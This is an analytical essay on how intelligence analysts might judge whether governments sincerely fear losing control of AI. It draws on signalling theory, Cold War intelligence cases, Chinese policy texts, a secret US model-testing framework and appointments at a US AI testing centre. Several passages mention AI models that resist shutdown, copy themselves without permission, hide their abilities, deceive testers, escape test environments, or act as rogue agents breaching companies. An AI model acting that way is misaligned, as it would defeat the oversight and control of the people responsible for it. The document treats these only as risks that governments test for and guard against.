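| Speech, then secret directive that pretenders often plant | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 52% |

The last two rows are alternatives for the same directive. They differ only in how likely the analyst thinks a staging state would be to arrange for its rival to find one. If that probability is 0.2, the analyst ends up close to undecided. An analyst who finds 0.05 and 0.2 equally plausible should use the average, 0.125, which gives about 64%.

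Analysts can easily go wrong if they ask only how well an observation fits with fear. The speech fits better (0.9) than the directive (0.4), but the directive is far stronger evidence of fear because pretenders produce it much less often. When an agency obtains a new document, its time is usually better spent estimating how often a government without fear would have produced it.

Failing to find a directive is also evidence, though weaker than finding one. A search comes up empty 60% of the time if the government is sincere and 95% of the time if it is staging its fear, so an analyst who put the probability of sincerity at 36% after the speech should lower it to about 26%.

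Two analysts who agree on every likelihood can still reach different conclusions, because they may start from different probabilities. After the speech and the unplanted directive, an analyst who started at 5% would reach 35%, while one who started at 60% would reach 94%. Analysts with different starting points can still usefully argue about the likelihoods, because those depend on how governments behave, not on how much each analyst initially trusted this government.

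### Indicators with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if, under each hypothesis, one observation does not make the next more likely. Indicators of what a government thinks often fail this test, because a single decision by a leader can produce dozens of them. For example, Chinese ministries and state newspapers repeat the themes of a leader's speech, and American agencies issue memos to carry out a president's executive order.

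Suppose an analyst collects a speech, a ministry circular, a newspaper editorial and a new research grant, and gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the four ratios gives 16, which would raise a belief of 30% to 87%. But if all four items follow automatically from one decision to make AI safety a public theme, and sincere governments make that decision twice as often as governments that are staging their concern, then the four items together have a ratio of 2. The analyst should then raise the belief only to 46%.

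Most cases fall somewhere in between. For each new item, the analyst has to ask how likely it was, given everything already seen, if the state is sincere and if it is staging its fear. If the circular follows the speech 90% of the time when a state is sincere and 75% of the time when it is staging, the circular multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.2, not 2.

A government that gives an insincere speech may be running a deception campaign, which might include planted documents. The 0.05 in the worked example therefore has to be the probability of obtaining a directive from a staging state that has already given the speech. That probability could be much higher than the probability for staging states in general.

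Indicators may also share a cause that has nothing to do with losing control of AI. After a foreign intelligence service steals a model, a government might tighten its internal rules, replace an official and delay a release, all within a month. An analyst might count three signs of fear, though the theft caused all three. Fewer indicators would be better evidence if their innocent explanations were different, because a sceptic would then need several coincidences to explain them away.

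### Four kinds of cost

The inequality represents cost as a single number, *c*, but what an observer can infer from a cost also depends on when the government incurs it and whether the government can avoid it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat or promise credible. They can tie their hands, by creating a political cost that they incur only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs, by incurring a cost immediately that they bear whatever happens later. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

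Real measures rarely have only one effect. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army both costs money and improves the odds of victory. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible again.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the cost comes and in whether the sender can avoid it. A sunk cost comes early and is unavoidable, while the cost of tied hands comes later and depends on what the sender does. Quek named the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

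| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Can its later conduct change the cost? | Example for loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that no company will train a larger model until outside testers confirm that operators can shut it down |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A national laboratory for testing whether models resist shutdown |
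| Installment cost | Later | No | A binding long-term commitment to pay for inspectors in every large data centre |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Manual back-up controls that let power grids and hospitals run with their AI switched off |

Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base in a foreign country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but Quek estimates that maintaining it costs about $260 million a year, and an ally can see that the United States has taken on that future expense. The signal is weaker if the sender can stop paying, so a government that can dismiss its inspectors next year may also need to tie its hands, for example by writing the inspectors' funding into law.

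Quek illustrates reducible costs with bomb shelters, which are expensive but make a war less damaging for a government that later fights one. Back-up controls likewise make an emergency shutdown less damaging for a government that may have to switch off its AI systems. They would be worth less to a government that never expects to do this. But they also help against cyberattacks, so they are only moderately specific evidence that a government fears losing control of AI.

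During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this report was among the key intelligence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. Quek counts the order as a reducible cost. It may also have been persuasive because Khrushchev learned of it through his own intelligence service rather than through an American announcement.

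To test the four mechanisms, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z did not leave a disputed territory. Each participant learned of one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 made X no more credible than no cost, but a cost of 10 made X much more credible. Reducible costs made X more credible even at 2.

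The participants were ordinary people judging invented countries' threats to fight, so intelligence analysts might judge a professed fear differently. Still, the result suggests that observers may largely ignore small sacrifices unless the sender can recover them by keeping its word.

### The four costs applied to AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this framework to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. Their examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large testing facilities. Installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. Reducible costs include investment in interpretable models,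 whose workings people can understand.

The report studies three cases: military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and companies' decisions about releasing large language models. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report criticised the hype around OpenAI's ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for at first holding back its chatbot Claude. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, also says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quarrelled with Toner over the report and tried to turn other directors against her. Toner has since called a pause by OpenAI a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

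However, a company's restraint is at most indirect evidence about its government. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. It also suggests that public and private action can be a powerful signal when combined. What an analyst can infer from such action depends on who led it. A delay is evidence about a ministry if the ministry imposed it on an unwilling company, but it is mostly evidence about the company if the company chose it.

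The framework has a weakness as a test of whether a government is afraid. CSET defines costly signals as acts for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That describes tying hands, but a government bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps every promise. Several of the examples also have low specificity. Interpretable models may be safer, but they are also easier to debug and sell, so a government with no fear might pay for them. Companies bear much of the cost of licensing, so to estimate *c*, an analyst has to ask how much of their loss the government would feel. It is likely to feel more of a national champion's loss than a minor firm's.

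### Shifting power and shifting preferences

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, uses the same four costs to examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Restraint is different from fear, because a government could be terrified of runaway AI and still intend to dominate its neighbours with AI it had under control. But two obstacles the paper describes also affect judgements about fear.

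How a state behaves while others constrain it may be a poor guide to what it will do once AI has made it far stronger, and a sum of money that looks enormous today could be trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. A government that is behind in the AI race loses little by calling for a slowdown, but it might lose a great deal by doing so if it later took the lead. A government that is ahead may call for a freeze to preserve its lead. In both cases, the analyst should ask whether the government would say the same if it were in the other position.

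The other obstacle is that preferences may shift. In standard signalling models, a state's type is fixed, but real leaders lose office and change their minds. Fear of losing control of AI is especially changeable because it is partly a judgement about facts. A government that sincerely holds this fear should become less afraid if someone finds a reliable way to control advanced models. An intercepted directive from two years ago may therefore be genuine but a poor guide to what the government believes now.

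Patell and Guest also explain why sunk costs may fail altogether as signals. A state that plans to exploit its rivals may gain more from reassuring them than a harmless state would, and so accept a higher cost to do it. In the inequality, *g* is then higher for the staging state. Suppose it gains 10 if its rival slows down while it races on in secret, and a sincere state gains only 3. If *v* is still 1 for the staging state and 6 for the sincere one, the staging state will accept a cost of up to 11 and the sincere state only up to 9, so the staging state will accept any cost that the sincere one would.

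A cost that falls only on cheats can restore the difference. If the staging state expects to lose 8 when its secret project is discovered, its limit falls to 3. Patell and Guest discuss such an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its commitment. They consider reducible costs among the more promising options, but doubt that any deposit could match the value of overwhelming superiority in AI. The arrangement also works only if someone can detect the cheating.

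### Why honest governments may stay silent

Yoder argues that a state has more trouble showing that it is peaceful than that it is willing to fight. A credible signal must harm a dishonest sender, but it need not harm an honest one. A government that means to fight loses little by threatening war in public, because it will never have to back down and can use the weapons it buys in the war. But a state that cuts its forces or gives up an advantage to show that it is peaceful becomes more vulnerable to the state it wants to reassure and to third parties, even if its intentions are benign.

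Tying hands also helps less with reassurances than with threats. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking reassuring promises than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. An American or Chinese leader who abandoned a promise to slow AI development might win applause at home for standing up to the other country.

A government that holds back its AI companies to prove its fear is offering this kind of reassurance, which requires a real sacrifice. Even a sincere government may decide that the sacrifice is too great and take only small steps, which a government faking fear could also take. An observer who sees only weak signals may therefore be unable to tell the two apart.

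Yoder allows that reassurance is possible. One remedy is for the receiver to maintain limited opposition whatever the sender does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. Washington could keep some export controls on AI chips however often Beijing spoke of losing control, and Beijing could keep building up its own chip industry whatever Washington promised. Either policy would lower *g*, and with it the temptation to stage. But a sincere government would also gain less by showing its fear, so fewer might bother to show it.

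## Internal directives and documents written for officials

A government that fears losing control of AI has to tell its own officials what to do about it, even if it says little abroad. Someone must order tests of the country's models, write emergency plans and decide who may switch off a data centre. Such instructions are hard to fake because officials act on them.

### Why a false order is expensive

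Suppose a government that is only pretending to fear losing control of AI orders its provinces to cut the power to any data centre where a model has copied itself without permission. The provinces hire inspectors and train engineers, and someone may eventually cut the power because of a false alarm. The order also spoils the information the government gets back, because officials who have to look for runaway models will report some even if there are none. The government could privately tell the provinces to ignore the order, but then every recipient would know it was fake.

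A government that fakes fear of losing control of AI in its internal orders misdirects its own officials. The harm grows with the number of officials who receive the order and with how much it asks of them. An instruction to "attach great importance to AI safety" misdirects nobody, so a government that is only pretending can issue it freely. Faking an instruction that names a ministry, a deadline and a procedure would do the government much more harm.

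It also matters whom the order offends. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War and argues that American policymakers believed Soviet leaders who put their own political position at risk, for example by acting against the military's interests. By that standard, an order that infuriates the head of a national champion is more persuasive than one that only burdens junior officials.

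A government can deceive a rival without misleading its own officials by writing a document that none of them will act on. In 1943 British intelligence officers dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer and released it off the Spanish coast, carrying a letter from one British general to another. The letter implied that the Allies would land in Greece, when they were preparing to invade Sicily. German intelligence obtained a copy and believed it. The general it was addressed to never acted on it, so it misled nobody in the British army. This trick is harder with standing instructions to hundreds of offices, because instructions that officials follow leave traces in budgets, meetings and replies.

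### How outsiders come to see an order

When an internal order leaks, an analyst should check whether officials tried to find and punish the source, because the government could have planted the order by giving it to a journalist itself. In April 2013 the Chinese Communist Party circulated an instruction, known as Document No. 9, that told officials to resist constitutional democracy, Western ideas of press freedom and other supposed dangers. It reached the foreign press within months, and in 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for leaking it. The prison term is some evidence that the document was genuine. No comparable Chinese order about losing control of AI appears to have become public.

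Intelligence agencies also intercept orders, as the British did with the Zimmermann telegram. A government that knows which of its channels a rival is reading can use those channels to deceive the rival. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, Allied signallers in England sent radio traffic for a largely fictitious army group to make German listeners expect an attack near Calais. The signallers had no other job, so the false messages did not confuse the real invasion force.

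Unlike an intercept, a defector can both bring documents and explain how colleagues reacted to them. But a rival can send a false defector, and suspecting this can do as much damage as being deceived. The CIA confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years because some of its officers thought the KGB had sent him. The agency later decided he was genuine.

Archives are the hardest source to falsify, because a forger would have to make the same story fit thousands of files in several ministries. A later government can still choose which files to open, and historians usually see them decades too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a rival. Published summaries of private meetings appear within hours, but the government writes them for publication and can mislead outsiders without planting anything, by leaving out what it does not want them to read.

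### The Soviet war scare

The closest precedent for judging a rival's fear from its internal orders comes from the early 1980s. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would search together for signs of a surprise attack, in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

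In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to the head of its London station. Officers had to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings and find out whether church leaders and bankers had received advance warning of war. They also had to watch the price of donated blood, on the theory that a government expecting mass casualties would buy more of it, although British donors give blood for free. The station had to report every two weeks.

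Oleg Gordievsky, an officer at the London station, had been spying for Britain since 1974 and passed copies of the instructions to British intelligence. He reported that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming details anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and headquarters then treated the details as confirmation. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew later published many of the documents in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

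In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram during the exercise that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. According to American documents released in 2021, the units in East Germany also received orders to load nuclear bombs onto some of their aircraft.

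In a Special National Intelligence Estimate of May 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded with confidence that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. They noted that the Soviet Union had not put its forces as a whole on a war footing. They also read Moscow's public talk of war largely as propaganda, meant to turn Western Europeans against the new American missiles arriving that winter.

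Moscow had a motive to exaggerate in speeches and newspaper articles, as the analysts said, but not in instructions that the KGB expected no Westerner to read. The absence of a general mobilisation was also weaker evidence than it looked, because a government that feared a surprise attack might avoid mobilising in case that provoked one.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the president, reopened the question in February 1990 with much more evidence. It concluded that the analysts had been too confident and had given too little weight to the possibility that the fear was real, so they had understated the danger when they reported to the president. The board wrote that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". Its review stayed secret until 2015.

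Part of the board's evidence was a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which its designers fixed at 100. They thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 its score was about 45. As with the RYAN instructions, the Soviet Union could not use the model to send the West a message while the West did not know about it.

The historian Simon Miles disagrees with the usual account of the scare. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses the archives of former Warsaw Pact states to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time of Able Archer and that the Pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. If he is right, Gordievsky passed on genuine instructions for a system that barely worked yet, and later writers mistook them for evidence of panic in Moscow.

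The board and Miles may both be partly right, because they emphasise different things. Soviet leaders who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 could dread another for years without believing that a particular exercise was cover for it.

The RYAN instructions are strong evidence that the KGB had not invented its interest in a first strike for a Western audience, about as strong as internal documents can provide. They were genuine and secret, and they took up a great deal of KGB officers' time. Even the mistake about blood donors supports this, since someone writing to impress British readers would probably have checked.

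The instructions are much weaker evidence of how afraid Soviet leaders were. A leader who put the chance of an attack at 2% might order the same search as one who put it at 50%, because missing the signs would be so terrible. Ambition could also have kept the operation going, since it was Andropov's project and KGB officers had good reason to look busy with it after he became Soviet leader in November 1982. Gordievsky's colleagues carried out the instructions without believing in the danger.

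An analyst who obtained a secret American or Chinese order to prepare for runaway AI would face the same limits. The order would show that someone with authority considered the danger worth preparing for, but not that the head of government agreed or would give up a lead in AI to avoid the danger.

### What moved the White House

A document can be excellent evidence without changing a leader's mind. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) measured what changed minds in Washington during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when Moscow repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified American documents. State Department cables showed what Soviet officials told Americans in private, and translated broadcasts and press releases showed what they said in public. White House papers showed how willing the president's circle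 thought Moscow was to use force.

For material actions, Katagiri and Min searched the New York Times and found 91 hostile acts. Of these, 81 involved stopped or held convoys or other transports, and the rest included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests. They then divided the documents into passages of about 300 words, coded some 1,900 by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They compared the weekly number of Soviet threats and hostile acts with the number of White House documents that expressed concern.

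Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements, while public statements had hardly any. One more hostile act eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by 12–16%, and one more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5–8%. The estimate for a public threat from a senior official was 2–3%, too small to distinguish from zero. These figures come from Katagiri and Min's April 2018 draft and differ slightly from the published ones.

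This ranking contradicts the idea that public threats are more credible because they make it harder for leaders to back down. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise. A private message could be aimed at one reader, but a Soviet leader speaking in public was addressing allies, neutral countries and Soviet citizens as well as Washington, so public statements varied more in how threatening they were. The White House also received far more public statements than anyone could read carefully.

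Katagiri and Min's method assumes that when threats and White House concern rose together, the threats caused the concern. It also measures what persuaded American officials, who may have been wrong. A private message to a rival is still a signal in Jervis's sense, and the method had no separate category for orders that Soviet leaders gave their own officials.

Their explanation still fits the speeches about AI. Xi's warning in Shanghai was meant for developing countries and Chinese companies as well as for Washington, so American officials may learn more from what Chinese diplomats tell them in a closed meeting. If the Berlin pattern holds, a halted training run would impress those officials more than either the speech or the private talks.

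### Chinese documents, graded by their readers

Outsiders have no access to any secret Chinese directive on losing control of AI, but officials are among the main readers of several published texts. The most skeptical is a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, summarised it in 2025. The table ranks five texts by how much each would mislead the people who use it if its contents were false.

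| Text | Main readers | What it asks of them | Cost of a false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Officials who handle disasters | Prepare for hazards that include AI | Highest, if local plans and drills follow |
| CAICT report, November 2025 | Regulators and companies | Deal with some AI risks before others | Moderate |
| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | Ministries and provinces | Set up oversight of AI safety | Moderate |
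| Summary of a Politburo study session, April 2025 | Officials at every level, and the public | Follow the leadership's general line | Low |
| Party journal essay, July 2026 | Party members | Think more broadly about human control | Very low |

The party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the national emergency plan. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2025), by Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, points out that the plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Provinces and ministries write their own plans to fit the national one, so an entry made only for show could waste officials' work across the country. But a local official can't tell from the word "AI" whether to prepare for a data leak, a wave of fake videos or a model that resists shutdown. There would be far better evidence that the government fears losing control if a provincial plan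 named the person who may order a shutdown, or if engineers practised one in a drill.

It is unclear what legal power the central government would use to halt AI development. According to AI Safety in China, the legal scholar Zhou Hui has called for a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development of especially dangerous AI. This suggests that the law does not already clearly allow it, although the party can often stop a company without a specific law.

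CAICT's researchers ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because they thought it was unlikely in the near term, though it would be extremely harmful. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. The researchers still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. They put much of their practical effort into testing 15 coding models, mainly for faulty code and whether they would help with cyberattacks, and rated two high-risk.

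A ranking is more informative than a mention, because a regulator with limited staff has to neglect something. This one suggests that specialists close to the industry ministry were not very frightened in late 2025. It is also evidence that the government was not coordinating a pretence of fear then, since a government doing so is unlikely to want its own think tank to publish reasons for doubting it. But the ranking is now a year old, and version 3.0 of the safety framework from the standards committee TC260, published since then, discusses models that resist shutdown.

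The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, adopted a long resolution on reform. One clause calls for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, in a passage that also deals with cybersecurity, disaster relief and food safety. Ministries take such clauses seriously because their budgets and their leaders' careers may depend on carrying them out. The party also prepared a study guide to the resolution for its officials, which uses stronger language than the resolution. The guide urges them to abandon unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, as The Economist reported in *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024).

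China's most powerful people attend Politburo study sessions, but outsiders see only official summaries. At the April 2025 session, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks from AI and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated this request in Shanghai fifteen months later, so an analyst should not count the two occasions as independent evidence. Still, the order shows that Xi had not invented the request for the foreigners in the Shanghai audience.

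The party's main theoretical journal published its essay the day before the Shanghai speech, which suggests that the essay was part of the preparation for it. Arcesati writes for DigiChina that the essay, taken at face value, points to a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in a world full of AI. A government could hold that view without expecting any model to resist shutdown.

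Experts in China often go further than the leadership. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, a committee of Chinese and foreign experts proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. *AI Safety in China* notes that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. The cyberspace regulator organises the conference, so its officials may well have read the experts' proposal, but that would not show that the Politburo agreed with it.

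### What "controllable" means

Many of these texts ask for AI that is 可控 (*kekong*), or "controllable". Like the English word, the Chinese one does not specify who should have control or what they should be able to prevent. Its meaning depends heavily on the words around it:

- 自主可控, "independent and controllable", usually describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.
- 安全可控, "secure and controllable", appears in China's National Security Law of 2015, where it refers to core technology, important information systems and data.
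- 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", is a common formula for AI. It can cover censorship and cybersecurity as well as the ability to stop a model.

According to the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi wanted China to build "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, and wanted AI itself to be "safe, reliable and controllable". "Controllable" is a correct translation in both phrases, but an analyst who searches the translation for that word and counts two references to runaway AI will be wrong about the first and may be wrong about the second.

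The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so the AI clause in the Third Plenum resolution could be about accidents, attacks or both.

The surrounding measures are a better guide than the adjective. Drafters who demand domestic chips probably have American export controls in mind, and those who demand filters for a chatbot's answers are probably thinking of censorship. Only a measure such as a reliable way to halt a model that disobeys its operators points clearly to concern about losing control of AI.

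The term 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", is more specific, though it does not always refer to runaway AI. In Shanghai, Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati sees as another clue. Inherent risks may include flaws in a model's design, which would matter even if no censor, hacker or foreign supplier were involved.

### The secret American testing framework

The United States has a document that resembles an internal directive more closely, but the public can't read it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the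 White House also refused to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and later sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes new models as already going through the secret review. The government then released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took part in the discussions. The lawsuit continued, and the assessment was still classified on 9 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

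Part of the framework's purpose is public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests models for their ability to hack. Under the executive order, national security officials set a secret threshold for this ability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

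These facts suggest low specificity. A government that feared only foreign hackers would still want to know what a model could break into, and the NSA would be an obvious choice to test that. Such a government would have less reason to test whether a model breaks into systems without being told to, which is closer to a loss of control. Stanciuc points out that the White House finished the framework only weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. Officials may therefore have had both dangers in mind, but outsiders can't tell whether the tests cover both.

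The framework's secrecy does not make it better evidence, because the government did not expect to hide it from everyone outside. Officials announced that it existed and discussed it with the industry. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Because it would have so many readers, the drafters had to allow for a leak or a theft by Chinese intelligence, whereas the KGB expected RYAN to stay secret.

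There are also ordinary reasons for keeping the framework secret. A company that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government that knew the threshold might learn which kinds of attack worried the NSA most. Protect Democracy's explanation is that secrecy makes it easier for the administration to favour some companies over others. A government with no fear of losing control of AI could have any of these motives, so the decision to classify the framework has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

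The framework's contents could reveal much more to someone who had them. Companies take part voluntarily, but NSA staff have to carry out the tests. If the framework required them to check whether models hide their abilities or try to escape from a test environment, scarce specialists would spend months doing so. A state that was only pretending to fear losing control would have little reason to waste their time this way, unless it expected a rival to read the instructions. Chinese intelligence officers with a stolen copy might therefore have good evidence about American fears, while a researcher in Washington without one has almost none.

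The same caution applies to comparing China and the United States. China has published several texts that mention AI safety, and the United States has kept its testing framework secret, but the Chinese government presumably has secret directives too. Comparing only published documents therefore reveals more about how secretive each government is than about how much it fears losing control of AI.

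The American text's value as evidence will also depend on how it is released. If the White House publishes it before a summit with Xi, Chinese analysts will have to ask whether officials edited it with them in mind. They will have less reason to suspect this if a court forces the administration to release it, although the government may still black out the most important passages.

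## Appointments, dismissals and the powers given to safety officials

The effect of an order about AI safety depends on the people who carry it out. A government that fears losing control of AI needs officials who understand the danger and can act on it, so a rival can learn something from its appointments. Appointments are much easier to observe than secret orders, because a government can seldom hide who runs an agency. But because foreigners can see its appointments, a government may choose someone partly to impress them.

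### Why appointments are informative

A president or party leader has a limited number of senior posts to give, and one that goes to a specialist in AI safety can't reward an ally. The appointee then acts on his or her own views, which may be awkward for a government that was only pretending to share them.

In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration assigned a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey, to review an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. The case seemed routine because the drug was already on sale in Europe. Kelsey thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more, despite repeated complaints from the manufacturer, until European doctors found that the drug caused severe birth defects. An official like Kelsey might soon use her power over AI models, even if the government had given it to her only for show.

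Dismissals also have drawbacks for a government, because they anger the official's patrons and the agency loses time while a successor learns the job. In May 1939 Joseph Stalin dismissed his foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, who was Jewish and had spent years seeking an alliance with Britain and France against Germany. Hitler told his generals in August that the news had struck him like a cannon shot, because he took it as a sign that Moscow was turning away from the Western powers. Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact the day after he said this. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin had already chosen Germany in May or only wanted closer control of his diplomats.

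In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest include personnel among the institutional means by which a state can show restraint.

### A scale of personnel evidence

The table ranks five arrangements by what they would cost a staging state.

| Arrangement | What the appointees can do | Cost to a staging state |
|---|---|---|
| Honorary adviser | Give speeches and advice | Almost none |
| Named body without its own staff | Represent the country at meetings | Very low |
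| Staffed institute | Test models that companies agree to share | Moderate, because it uses scarce specialists and may embarrass national champions |
| Institute with a legal right to test models before release | Examine models that companies would rather keep to themselves | High, because companies lose time and secrecy |
| Official who can stop a release | Keep a finished model off the market | Highest, if the official is likely to use the power |

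Suppose a government would lose 40, in revenue and in ground to its rival, if a release were stopped, and a determined official has a 20% chance of stopping it. Appointing that official carries an expected loss of 8. In the earlier laboratory example, a sincere state would accept a loss of up to 9 and a staging state up to 4, so only the sincere state would make the appointment. A compliant official with a 5% chance of stopping the release would reduce the expected loss to 2, which both kinds of state would accept. A rival therefore needs to know who holds the post as well as what powers come with it.

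A government may also keep the power to overrule or dismiss the official, though a fixed term makes dismissal harder. Its behaviour is most revealing after the official has stopped a national champion's model, because a government that is only pretending to fear losing control of AI will be tempted to reverse the decision or replace the official.

The grounds on which an official may block a model are evidence of which risk the government fears. An official who may block a model only if it would help hackers is guarding against misuse. Power to block a model because it evades shutdown or deceives its testers would point much more clearly to fear of losing control.

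### The American testing centre

The United States has had a staffed institute since November 2023, when the Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new vocabulary. Dropping "safety" from the name required no sacrifice and is weak evidence of anything, especially since the centre kept many of its functions.

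In May 2026 the centre's position even seemed to be improving. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements gave the centre access to models but no power to block them.

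The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. At OpenAI, he had led research on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, a central problem in keeping control of AI. He lost the job within days. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, reports instead that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

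If the Post is right, the reversal is modest evidence that the administration's top officials do not fear losing control of AI. Few people have Burns's expertise, so a government with that fear would have had good reason to overlook the quarrel.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) also lists posts in naval research, in the White House and at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Fall was an experienced science administrator rather than a specialist in AI safety. He resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In early November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs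 its parent institute.

Meanwhile the White House had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models as the administration carried out Trump's new executive order on testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026 summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials involved included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Journal expected the centre to keep testing models and working with other agencies. It linked the pause to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, which are fears of misuse rather than of losing control.

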